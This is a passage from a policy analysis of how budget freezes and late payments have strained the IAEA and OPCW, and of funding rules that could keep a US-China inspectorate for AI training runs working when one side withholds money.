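Late payments are harder to absorb because governments have restrained the IAEA's budget for decades. From the 1960s, the main Western contributors consulted each other through the Geneva Group about the rising costs of international organisations, whose membership was growing fast. In the 1980s, according to APLN, the group began to impose zero real growth across the UN system, meaning that budgets could rise only with inflation. The policy later became zero nominal growth, under which a budget stays the same in cash and buys less each year as prices rise.

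For 2026 and 2027, IAEA staff proposed zero real growth, which meant raising the budget by 3.8 per cent a year to cover higher prices. Members agreed only to zero nominal growth, which kept the budget at €442.1 million a year. The proposed increases would have added €16.8 million in the first year and €34.2 million in the second, so the agency got €51.0 million less than its staff had proposed. The agency had found €4.4 million of efficiencies for the same period, less than a tenth of that shortfall.

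A budget freeze takes no account of how much there is to inspect. Nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent in the five years to 2014, so a budget that only kept up with prices would have bought about 12 per cent less inspection per tonne. According to the EU, the IAEA's internal oversight office has also found that pressure from the current freeze may fragment the agency's efforts and spread them too thinly. Supporters of a freeze can say that it makes an organisation look for savings, and the IAEA has found some.

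The freeze came from more than one side. Developing countries complained about it, and the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) noted that the 2027 budget would mean a further cut of 3.8 per cent in real terms. But the group's main worry was the balance between safeguards and technical help, so its members might oppose an increase that went entirely to inspectors.

### Why donors cannot simply hire more inspectors

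GAO has described how a frozen budget limits the number of IAEA inspectors. The agency is not allowed to pay inspectors' salaries from voluntary contributions, so these must come from its regular budget. If that budget stays flat while salaries rise, the agency can afford fewer inspectors, however much donors give.

A budget freeze can force the IAEA to cut staff within a year. According to the G77, staff costs take up 74 per cent of the agency's operational regular budget, and its Director General has set a ceiling of 75 per cent. If pay rose by 3.8 per cent a year, the same as the price increase that members refused, keeping every post would take 76.8 per cent of a frozen budget after one year and 79.7 per cent after two. To stay under the ceiling, the agency would have to cut about 2 per cent of its posts in the first year and about 6 per cent in total by the end of the second. It could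 spare the inspectors by cutting staff in other departments, but those departments have supporters too.

Paying inspectors from a common budget makes it harder for an inspected country to claim credibly that they work for its opponent. North Korea could say this if Japan paid for the inspectors who visited it, and Iran could if the United States paid. A common budget also prevents a donor from ending an inspector's job by stopping a grant.

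The rule becomes a problem when a large new task arrives. Suppose an agency has 200 inspectors who each spend 100 days a year in the field, for a total of 20,000 days. A new agreement then requires 1,000 days of inspection in one country. Donors offer to buy the cameras and pay for the laboratory work, but they may not hire anyone. Unless members enlarge the regular budget, the 1,000 days must come from visits to other countries, cutting inspection there by 5 per cent. Donors would then decide where inspectors went, even though they paid for none of them.

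### What donors choose, and the case of Iran

Voluntary contributions have become a large part of the IAEA's income. In about 2017, members paid roughly $400 million a year in compulsory contributions and gave another $158 million, or about 28 per cent of the total, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Budget Cuts Threaten Global Security*. By the G77's account, voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2025, or about €246 million. The two figures may count slightly different things. Much of this money pays for work other than inspection, such as protecting nuclear material from theft and helping countries use nuclear technology.

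Donors influence the agency's work partly because its plans list more activities than its budget covers. The 2026 budget lists €159.4 million of running costs and €28.2 million of investment as "unfunded", together equal to 42 per cent of the regular budget. Each item goes ahead only if someone offers to pay for it, so donors can choose which ones do. The G77 warned that relying too much on donors' money could harm the agency's effectiveness and independence. The European Union, whose members are among the donors, thinks the agency's work on nuclear security already relies on it too much.

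Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA checked those limits on site. This added to the agency's ordinary inspections after a long period in which its budget had not grown in real terms. According to APLN, safeguarding Iran's programme and earlier inspections in Iraq were among the demands that led the agency to rely more on voluntary contributions. Because those contributions could not pay inspectors, the agency had to either move experienced people to Iran from other work or persuade members to pay for more of them.

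The argument for this arrangement is that the work in Iran could not wait. Members can take years to agree on a larger regular budget, while a donor can send money as soon as its own government agrees. If the IAEA had waited, it might have been short of equipment when it most needed to establish what Iran had. Checks on Iran's enrichment also benefited many countries that paid nothing extra for them.

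This defence is convincing for an emergency that donors care about. It is weaker for a country that no rich government is worried about, or one that a rich government would like to protect. Voluntary contributions can also fall. Those to the IAEA fell by 5.1 per cent in 2025, which accounted for some €13 million of the €16 million drop in its revenue. During the 2023 shortage, Grossi thanked the US ambassador for letting the agency use some American money "in a creative way" to get through the month. The agency needed this permission from a government whose late payments may have contributed to the shortage.

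### The chemical weapons inspectorate runs out of reserves

The OPCW's shortage in late 2026 had a clearer effect on its work. Its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget and had used up its €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. She told staff that the organisation would pause operational activities in December while it revised its 2027 plans. By October the United States had paid 20 per cent of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert.

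That left €13.6 million unpaid, which is most but not all of the missing quarter. ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), citing The Washington Post, also reports that the United States had paid about a fifth, but puts its yearly bill at about $90 million, close to the OPCW's whole budget. The lower figure is much more plausible, since 22 per cent of $91 million is $20 million.

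| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | June 2026: cash until mid-August | November 2026: activities may stop on 1 January 2027 |
| Money missing | €124.2 million (reported in May) | A quarter of a $91 million budget |
| Reserve | Proposal to raise it to one month's budget | €8 million, all spent |
| Effect on field work | No publicly known cuts to inspections for lack of cash | Pause announced for December |

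After Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria in December 2024, OPCW inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government had never declared. They were preparing to destroy the weapons when a shortage of money led to the pause. The shortage could also interrupt investigations in Ukraine and prevent a response to a new emergency, for example in Sudan, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب*.

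In November Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000, but both tied the money to particular purposes, such as the Syria missions and training, so it could not cover the general shortfall. Even deployments to Syria that donors were partly funding were among the activities due to pause. A grant for a mission is of little use if the organisation cannot pay for the staff, travel and security that the mission also needs. Donors can therefore keep urgent inspections going only while other members fund the organisation's general operations.

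The US State Department told The Washington Post that it constantly assesses whether the OPCW can handle American taxpayers' money responsibly. It said it supports the OPCW's mission but wants the organisation to be as efficient and effective as possible within its budget. By this account, Washington was using its payments as leverage over management, and there is little sign that it had turned against inspection. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified two agencies facing limits on American money as directly advancing "U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability".

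### A penalty that starts after two years

The IAEA's only sanction for not paying is to take away a member's vote once it is more than two years in arrears. On the 2026 figures, the United States could owe nearly €220 million before losing its vote, and China nearly €170 million. Together they could owe almost 90 per cent of a year's compulsory contributions and still vote on the budget.

The penalty is even less effective against a member that pays in full but late. A government that always pays nine months after the start of the year never comes near the limit, yet every year the agency must borrow from its reserve or postpone work. The IAEA urged members to say by 1 January 2026 when they would pay, because it bases its cash forecasts, and so its programme, on their answers, but a member that misses its own date faces no penalty.

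APLN's article, by two former Australian officials with long experience of the agency, says the two-year rule has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. That seems right, and it matters because permanently losing the American contribution would do far more damage than a delay. But the article also calls the current delays "bullying behaviour" that could unduly influence the agency's priorities. It contrasts the two largest payers with Japan, South Korea and Australia, which pay in full and on time and so help make up for the delays.

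Grossi was more forgiving in August 2026, when he was asked about American funding for the UN while running for Secretary-General. He said it was not "illogical" for a country that pays 22 to 25 per cent of the costs to hold back money if it dislikes an institution's direction, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He added that compulsory contributions are an obligation. A candidate for that post had good reason not to offend Washington, but his remark also describes a system in which the members best able to change an organisation by withholding money are the hardest for it to punish.

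### If two payers fund an AI inspectorate

With the United States and China as its only payers, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let either country block the budget that pays for inspections of that country. Approving the budget and then paying late would be easier, because a late payment needs no vote or public refusal, and the government can blame its parliament or its accounting calendar.

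Suppose countries A and B each pay half of an agency's $100 million budget, and the agency spends it equally on inspecting the two. A then stops paying into the common budget but gives $30 million that the agency may spend only on inspecting B.

| What A does | A pays | Spent inspecting A | Spent inspecting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays its full share | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Pays nothing | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
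| Withholds its share, gives $30 million for inspecting B | $30 million | $25 million | $55 million |

In the last row, A saves $20 million, and the agency spends more than twice as much on inspecting B as on inspecting A. All the money for inspections in A comes from B. A rule like the IAEA's would limit this, because A's gift could pay for equipment and analysis but not inspectors. Even without such a rule, B would probably not accept this arrangement for long. It would stop paying too, and inspections would end in both countries, much as they did under New START when Russia refused inspections and the United States then did the same.

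But A might need only a short gap. If a forbidden training run took three months, a developer could complete eight in a row before a penalty took effect after two years. The penalty would also work badly with two payers. If A lost its vote in a council of two, B would set the budget alone, and A would more likely leave the agreement than accept that. At the IAEA, a member that loses its vote still faces some 180 others, none of which can control the agency alone.

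The nuclear and chemical record shows that large payers can do this kind of damage. The OPCW announced its pause largely because one member had not paid, and late payments had also contributed to its cuts in 2001. The IAEA's break from inspecting American plants in the early 1990s is weaker evidence, because a tight budget does not show that the United States withheld money to stop the inspections.

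The record does not show a government withholding money to avoid inspection. The United States and China would have gained little by trying this at the IAEA, which inspects very few of their facilities. Both are also late in paying the UN, which does not inspect their weapons. In July 2026 the United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2 billion, including sums from past years, and China owed about $430 million, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments*. The UN's controller said China usually pays in instalments.

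Some American delays come from Congress. The final 2026 funding bill for the State Department withholds 10 per cent of the American contribution to the UN or any UN agency until the department confirms, among other things, that the agency is "taking credible steps to combat anti-Israel bias", according to Jewish Insider's *2026 State Dept. funding bill leverages U.S. funding to combat antisemitism* (2026). The clause may not apply to the IAEA, because it has its own statute and budget, but an AI agency within the UN system could lose money over a dispute unrelated to AI or inspection.

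Under an AI agreement, each of the two governments would want inspectors in the other's data centres, so each would have a stronger reason to pay than it has at the IAEA, where its dues mostly fund inspections in third countries. Each would also have more to hide. Both pay their IAEA dues late even though they can easily afford them, so being able to afford the dues of an AI agreement would not ensure that they paid on time.

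Payments can be late for many innocent reasons, so a deliberate delay would be hard to recognise. START I's deadlines and written records helped a government tell a delay from a refusal, but a missing payment looks the same whatever the reason. If Congress held up the American share of an AI inspectorate's budget, Chinese officials would see fewer inspections of American data centres and could not tell whether the cause was a dispute in Washington or an attempt to hide a training run.

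## Funding rules that would keep inspection of both sides comparable

Negotiators can write an agreement under which inspections continue for months after a government misses a payment, though they cannot make it pay on time. To keep inspection of both sides comparable, the funding rules would have to deal with five problems. A fixed budget may have to cover two countries with very different numbers of sites, a large payer may withhold its share, and a donor may tie its money to inspecting one country. A party may also control the list from which inspectors choose, or be too poor to use its treaty rights. Eight rules could help. Researchers have proposed some of them for AI, and the others are inferences from nuclear and chemical inspection.

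### Fixing the amount of inspection

The agreement could set a minimum detection probability and apply it to every party. Suppose it requires a 40 per cent chance, each quarter, of catching a forbidden training run at any one large declared site. If a visit to the site of the run has an 80 per cent chance of uncovering it, inspectors have to visit half of each country's large sites every quarter. A country with 300 such sites would receive 150 visits, and one with 100 would receive 50. Such a clause would keep inspection comparable between countries with different numbers of sites, and it would have prevented the IAEA from going four years without selecting an American plant.

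The nearest precedent is the IAEA's old Safeguards Criteria, but those were the agency's own planning rules and did not oblige members to pay for meeting them. Choosing the figure for AI would be a political decision, as the choice between three and seven inspections was in 1963. The parties could also manipulate the figure through the assumptions behind it. If they assumed a 90 per cent success rate for visits when the true rate was 45 per cent, the agency would make half the visits it needed. The parties could check the rate by staging mock violations and counting how many the inspectors found.

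A minimum also needs a budget that grows with the industry. A yearly charge on declared chips, like the levy already described, would provide one without a new vote. Shea gives the precedent of the US government, which in 2006 was collecting a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity to pay for disposing of spent fuel. A reactor that generated eight billion kilowatt-hours in a year owed $8 million. Shea thought a charge for nuclear inspection might fit best in a new treaty, and an agreement on AI would be a new treaty.

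The agency's income from the charge depends on the number of chips, but the cost of its visits depends on the number of sites. If a country spread its chips over many more sites, the agency would have more places to visit and no more money.

### Protecting the money from the payers

Before inspections began, each government could deposit several months of contributions with a third party, such as a central bank that neither government controls. If a government missed a payment, the third party would release money from that government's deposit without its permission. The IAEA's Working Capital Fund does part of this, but the agency holds the money itself, and the fund covers only a few weeks. The UN account for Iraqi oil revenue was better protected, but only because Iraq had lost a war.

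A deposit runs out, and a government that has stopped paying will probably not refill it. The country whose currency the bank holds could also put pressure on the bank, so the parties might split the money between dollars and renminbi. Shea's proposal for an endowment would avoid some of these problems. It would have used donations from foundations, the nuclear industry, the public and governments to fund nuclear inspection and peaceful nuclear projects. An endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $4 billion to provide $160 million annually. The two powers could afford that, but they would have to pay 25 years of contributions at the start.

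Donations earmarked for inspecting one country need a different safeguard. The IAEA bans paying inspectors from voluntary contributions, but donors can still influence where existing inspectors go. An AI agreement could close this gap by letting earmarked donations pay only for visits that are needed to meet a country's required minimum and that the budget cannot cover. A government that stopped paying its dues could not then use a $30 million donation to buy extra inspections of its rival.

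Protecting salaries does not by itself keep good inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW already loses experienced people because of its seven-year limit on employment. An AI agency would lose engineers even faster if it had a similar limit and also paid well below industry salaries.

### Choosing sites and publishing the record

A party that controls which sites are listed for inspection can avoid scrutiny even when the inspection budget is generous. Scher and colleagues have proposed much of what a jointly checked list would need. Their draft requires each country to register the location, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips in its covered clusters. Other parties can watch the country gather its chips into declared facilities and can accompany its authorities during the process. The START I parties exchanged similar information about missiles, including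 site diagrams and coordinates. The United States can withdraw sites from its IAEA list. An AI agreement should prevent this by keeping each site on its list until inspectors confirm that the site's chips have moved to another declared site or been destroyed.

The two powers could then choose sites by a lottery that neither controls. Suppose a country has 300 numbered sites. Each power gives the agency a sealed number between 1 and 300, and the agency adds the two, subtracting 300 if the total exceeds 300. If the numbers are 187 and 245, the sum is 432 and the team visits site 132. Neither power can steer the result without knowing the other's number. The agency would publish both numbers after the visit so the powers could check the draw. It would have to keep the result from the host until the team arrived, much as START I teams named their site only after landing.

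A lottery cannot select an undeclared site, and it may select a declared site where inspectors can see very little. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows foreign inspectors less physical access to data centres that matter for national security, and it acknowledges that other countries may see this as unfair. A government could classify many sites as sensitive to limit inspectors' access. The agreement should therefore require the methods used at sensitive sites to be as likely to detect violations as ordinary visits are elsewhere.

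An annual report on the inspection effort in each country would reveal unequal treatment. American and Russian officials reported how many New START inspections each side had made. A count of visits alone can mislead, so the report should also include inspector-days, refused requests and the estimated chance of detection. Publishing these figures can embarrass a government but cannot force it to pay. A country that expected the figures to show it was under-inspected might also prefer to stay that way.

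### When the agency cannot send anyone

If the agency ran short of money, the agreement could let governments send their own inspectors to carry out the visits it missed. Scher and colleagues provide for parallel checks by the United States and China. Using a shortage of money as the trigger is an inference from the missile treaties. A government that withheld its dues would then face inspectors from its rival instead of international ones, and would probably like that less.

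This right helps rich countries most. A poor member could use it only by placing a few people on another country's team, as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed. Replacing the agency's inspectors with national teams could also reduce remote monitoring. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones. The agency's cameras and sensors should therefore keep running when national teams take over.

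Jointly built equipment would make that easier, since both powers would already trust the readings. The options include the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose and the checking computers that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes. The closest nuclear precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Shared equipment also helps a poor member that could not build its own. But one side might find a flaw in the common design and conceal it.

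Shea suggested connecting safeguards equipment to a nuclear plant's controls, so that the plant could not keep running after the equipment detected something abnormal. American meat plants likewise cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present, a rule that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft's shutdown rule for AI chips would work similarly. But a government could use such a rule to damage a rival's economy, so both powers would probably have to approve any shutdown.

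The table shows how far each rule deals with the five failures, and where it comes from.

| Rule | Unequal numbers of sites | Withheld money | Tied money | Controlled list | Poor party | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum detection probability | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, if an agency does the visits | Inferred from IAEA criteria |
| Budget that follows declared compute | Partly | No | No | No | No | Inferred from Shea's nuclear surcharge |
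| Reserve held by a third party | No | For some months | No | No | No | Inferred from UN and IAEA funds |
| Protected inspectors' pay | No | No | Partly | No | No | Inferred from IAEA practice |
| Random choice from a checked list | No | No | Partly | Yes, for declared sites | No | List proposed for AI by Scher and colleagues, lottery inferred |
| Yearly publication by country | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Inferred from New START |
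| National inspectors in a shortage | No | Partly | No | No | Only on shared teams | Parallel checks proposed for AI by Scher and colleagues, trigger inferred |
| Jointly built equipment | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Proposed for AI by Harack and colleagues |

### A combined design

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs and 30 other states join them. The numbers here are invented, although the American and Chinese shares of computing are close to recent estimates. An inspection agency covers 500 large sites, with 300 in the United States, 100 in China and 100 in the other states. Every quarter, inspectors visit half of each country's sites, chosen by lottery. When they visit a site that is breaking the cap, they detect the violation 80 per cent of the time.

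| | United States | China | 30 other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large declared sites | 300 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Declared computing, in H100-equivalents | 12 million | 2 million | 2 million | 16 million |
| Visits a year | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of catching a run in a quarter | 40% | 40% | 40% | |
| Contribution a year | $64 million | $64 million | $32 million | $160 million |
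| Deposit with the bank | $32 million | $32 million | $16 million | $80 million |

The 40 per cent figure applies to a run at one site that lasts exactly one calendar quarter. A three-month run that began halfway through a quarter would have a 36 per cent chance of being visited, because only half of each quarter's visits would fall within it. For a run that lasted all year, the chance would be 87 per cent.

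The total budget is $10 for each declared H100-equivalent, or $160 million. The agency pays 200 inspectors $200,000 each, or $40 million in all. They work in teams of four, and each team makes 20 visits a year. Travel, equipment and analysis cost $60,000 a visit, or $60 million in all. The agency spends another $30 million searching for undeclared sites and $30 million on laboratories and administration.

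Each additional large site needs two visits a year, which together cost $200,000 including pay. A charge of $10 a chip covers that cost only if the site holds at least 20,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement would need a minimum charge for each site. Otherwise, a country could weaken inspection by building many smaller sites.

Total funding rises and falls with declared computing, but the United States and China each pay 40 per cent of it. If shares also depended on declared computing, the United States would pay 75 per cent, and the agency would lose three-quarters of its income if American payments stopped. China might object to paying as much as a country with six times its computing power, but 600 of the 1,000 visits would take place in the United States, and China has most reason to fund those. The other states divide the remaining 20 per cent according to wealth, so the poorest pay very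 little and still benefit from the same inspections.

### A year without American money

On 1 January the United States stops paying but continues to admit inspectors. The agency needs $40 million a quarter and now receives $24 million. In each of the first two quarters, the bank covers the $16 million shortfall from the American deposit, and the agency cuts nothing.

The American deposit is empty by July, so the agency follows the order of priority written into the agreement. It pays its inspectors $10 million for the quarter, cuts spending on laboratories and administration from $7.5 million to $5 million, and uses the remaining $9 million for 150 visits instead of 250. It also pauses the search for undeclared sites.

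The agency makes all the visits due in China and the other states and uses its remaining 50 visits in the United States. China and the other members now have the right to send their own inspectors to make the 100 visits still due in the United States. At $100,000 a visit, this costs them $10 million a quarter.

| Quarter | Agency's money | Agency visits to the US | National visits to the US | Visits to China | Visits to other states | Search for undeclared sites |
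|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $40 million | 150 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Continues |
| April to June | $40 million | 150 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Continues |
| July to September | $24 million | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | Paused |
| October to December | $24 million | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | Paused |

Every country still receives its full number of visits, and the chance of detection stays at 40 per cent as long as the national teams are as good as the agency's. If the agency had no reserve and instead cut all its visits by 40 per cent from January, the chance would drop to 24 per cent everywhere, including in countries that had paid.

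The design protects inspection of declared sites much better than it protects the search for hidden ones. A government with a secret data centre might stop paying in order to weaken that search. The other members could restore it for six quarters by drawing $7.5 million a quarter from their own deposits, which hold $48 million, but they would be spending the money that protects them against a second default.

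Some of the agency's inspectors would also be idle on full pay because the agency couldn't afford their flights. Members could pay $60,000 a visit to send these inspectors, which would be cheaper than sending their own teams. The rule on tied gifts would allow this, since the money would only bring American inspections up to the minimum. China might still prefer to spend more and get its evidence first-hand.

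The design works less well if China stops paying. After six months the agency would again be 100 visits short each quarter, but only 50 visits are due in China. Even if American teams made all of those, the agency would have money for only 150 of the 200 visits due elsewhere. Paying for the remaining 50 would take $3 million a quarter from the deposits of members that had paid.

If the United States also refused the Chinese teams, only the agency's 50 visits a quarter would remain there. The chance of catching a forbidden run in the United States would fall to about 13 per cent, while the chance in China would stay at 40 per cent. China would probably not tolerate this for long, and the agreement might collapse. But turning away inspectors, unlike paying late, would at least be an open breach.

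### Would great powers accept automatic rules?

Recent diplomacy gives good reason to doubt it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers the old treaty-based approach unlikely to work among three nuclear powers of comparable standing. The US-Chinese arrangements of September 2026 have no verification or enforcement mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

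A country that expects to win the AI race may have a reason to refuse such an agreement. According to a War on the Rocks article on arms control, if a large lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leader would have little incentive to accept monitoring that warned its rival. The US Congress might also dislike payments that rose every year without its approval.

These objections mostly concern whether the two powers would sign. If they did agree to inspections, each would gain something from automatic rules, because the rules would also protect its inspections of the other. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets either power veto the budget. That veto could also protect a minimum written into the text, since China and the United States could each block the other's attempt to lower it.

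The draft also lets the head of the technical body immediately change the training thresholds, the size of covered clusters or the limits on research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the two powers approve it. An agreement could treat emergency spending the same way. It could also limit how fast contributions rise, for example to 15 per cent a year, but the agency might then be unable to meet its minimum if computing grows quickly.

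Great powers would probably accept the minimum and the publication rule more easily than the reserve. The minimum applies equally to both, and publication costs little. The reserve would require them to deposit money that a foreign bank can release without their permission, and legislatures tend to guard their control over money. If the reserve proved impossible, the right to send national inspectors would matter more, because it does not depend on the other side's payments.

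### Does a fixed minimum waste money?

Under a minimum level of inspection, inspectors have to visit sites that nobody suspects. The IAEA moved away from uniform targets partly to avoid this. The worst case is also a poor basis for deciding how much to inspect. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) argues that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. If negotiators set the minimum at 90 per cent because they feared a catastrophic secret project, they would pay for many visits that added little.

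The worked design would cost little relative to the industry it covers. The declared chips would be worth nearly $500 billion at about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, and the agency's whole annual budget would be about 0.03 per cent of that. Unsuspected sites also need some visits to deter violators from using them.

If the rule sets a probability of detection rather than a number of visits, the agency can save money as its equipment improves. Suppose sensors catch 30 per cent of violations, and that what they miss is unrelated to what inspectors miss. Inspectors then have to find only a seventh of the violations the sensors miss, which takes about 90 visits a quarter instead of 250. A government that wanted fewer visits could exaggerate how well the sensors worked, which is another reason to measure success rates honestly.

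Some waste would remain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that preparations for automated AI research should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely. Verification research could meet that standard, because better methods would be useful under many kinds of agreement. A thousand visits a year would be harder to justify if the danger turned out to be small. The agreement could therefore require both powers to review the minimum every few years, but keep the existing one in force until they agree on a new one.

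### Institutions that could prepare the rules

Negotiators would need figures that nobody has measured yet, such as how often an inspection of a data centre finds a violation and how much a visit costs. Experts from both countries could work on these before their governments agree to any limit. Panda and McKeon, who argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, propose an exchange of verification experts. Brookings and Tsinghua University already have a channel for such work, a US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security that has run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that participants in the dialogue recently proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and limits on AI around nuclear command systems, but neither government has formally endorsed them.

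Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both trust. Mock inspections would suit such a project. One team could hide a banned workload in a test data centre and the other could look for it, then they could swap roles. After enough trials, the two sides would have a shared estimate of how often a visit finds a hidden workload, which they could use to calculate the minimum number of visits.

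Countries without leading AI companies could host some of this work. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia would be a credible contributor because it has no leading AI companies to favour and no advanced programme that could use a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States would keep China from seeing it as neutral. Australia has 160 data centres, where researchers could test whether patterns of electricity use reveal AI training. The article recommends that the Australian government fund a research programme planned jointly by its nuclear safeguards office and its AI Safety Institute.

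The article also describes how Australia took the nuclear test-ban treaty to the UN General Assembly in 1996, when the negotiations required consensus and a single state could block the text. A similar move could get funding rules for AI inspection adopted there, but it could not make the United States or China accept them.

Both powers would have to build most of the domestic capacity they need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even a channel for reporting AI incidents would require rules obliging companies to report to their own governments, and probably dedicated technical staff. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the yearly budget of the US government's main AI testing centre at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. They add that China has no equivalent central body,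 although several of its agencies have authority over AI companies. At the salaries in the worked design, the US centre's whole budget would pay for 75 of the design's 200 inspectors.
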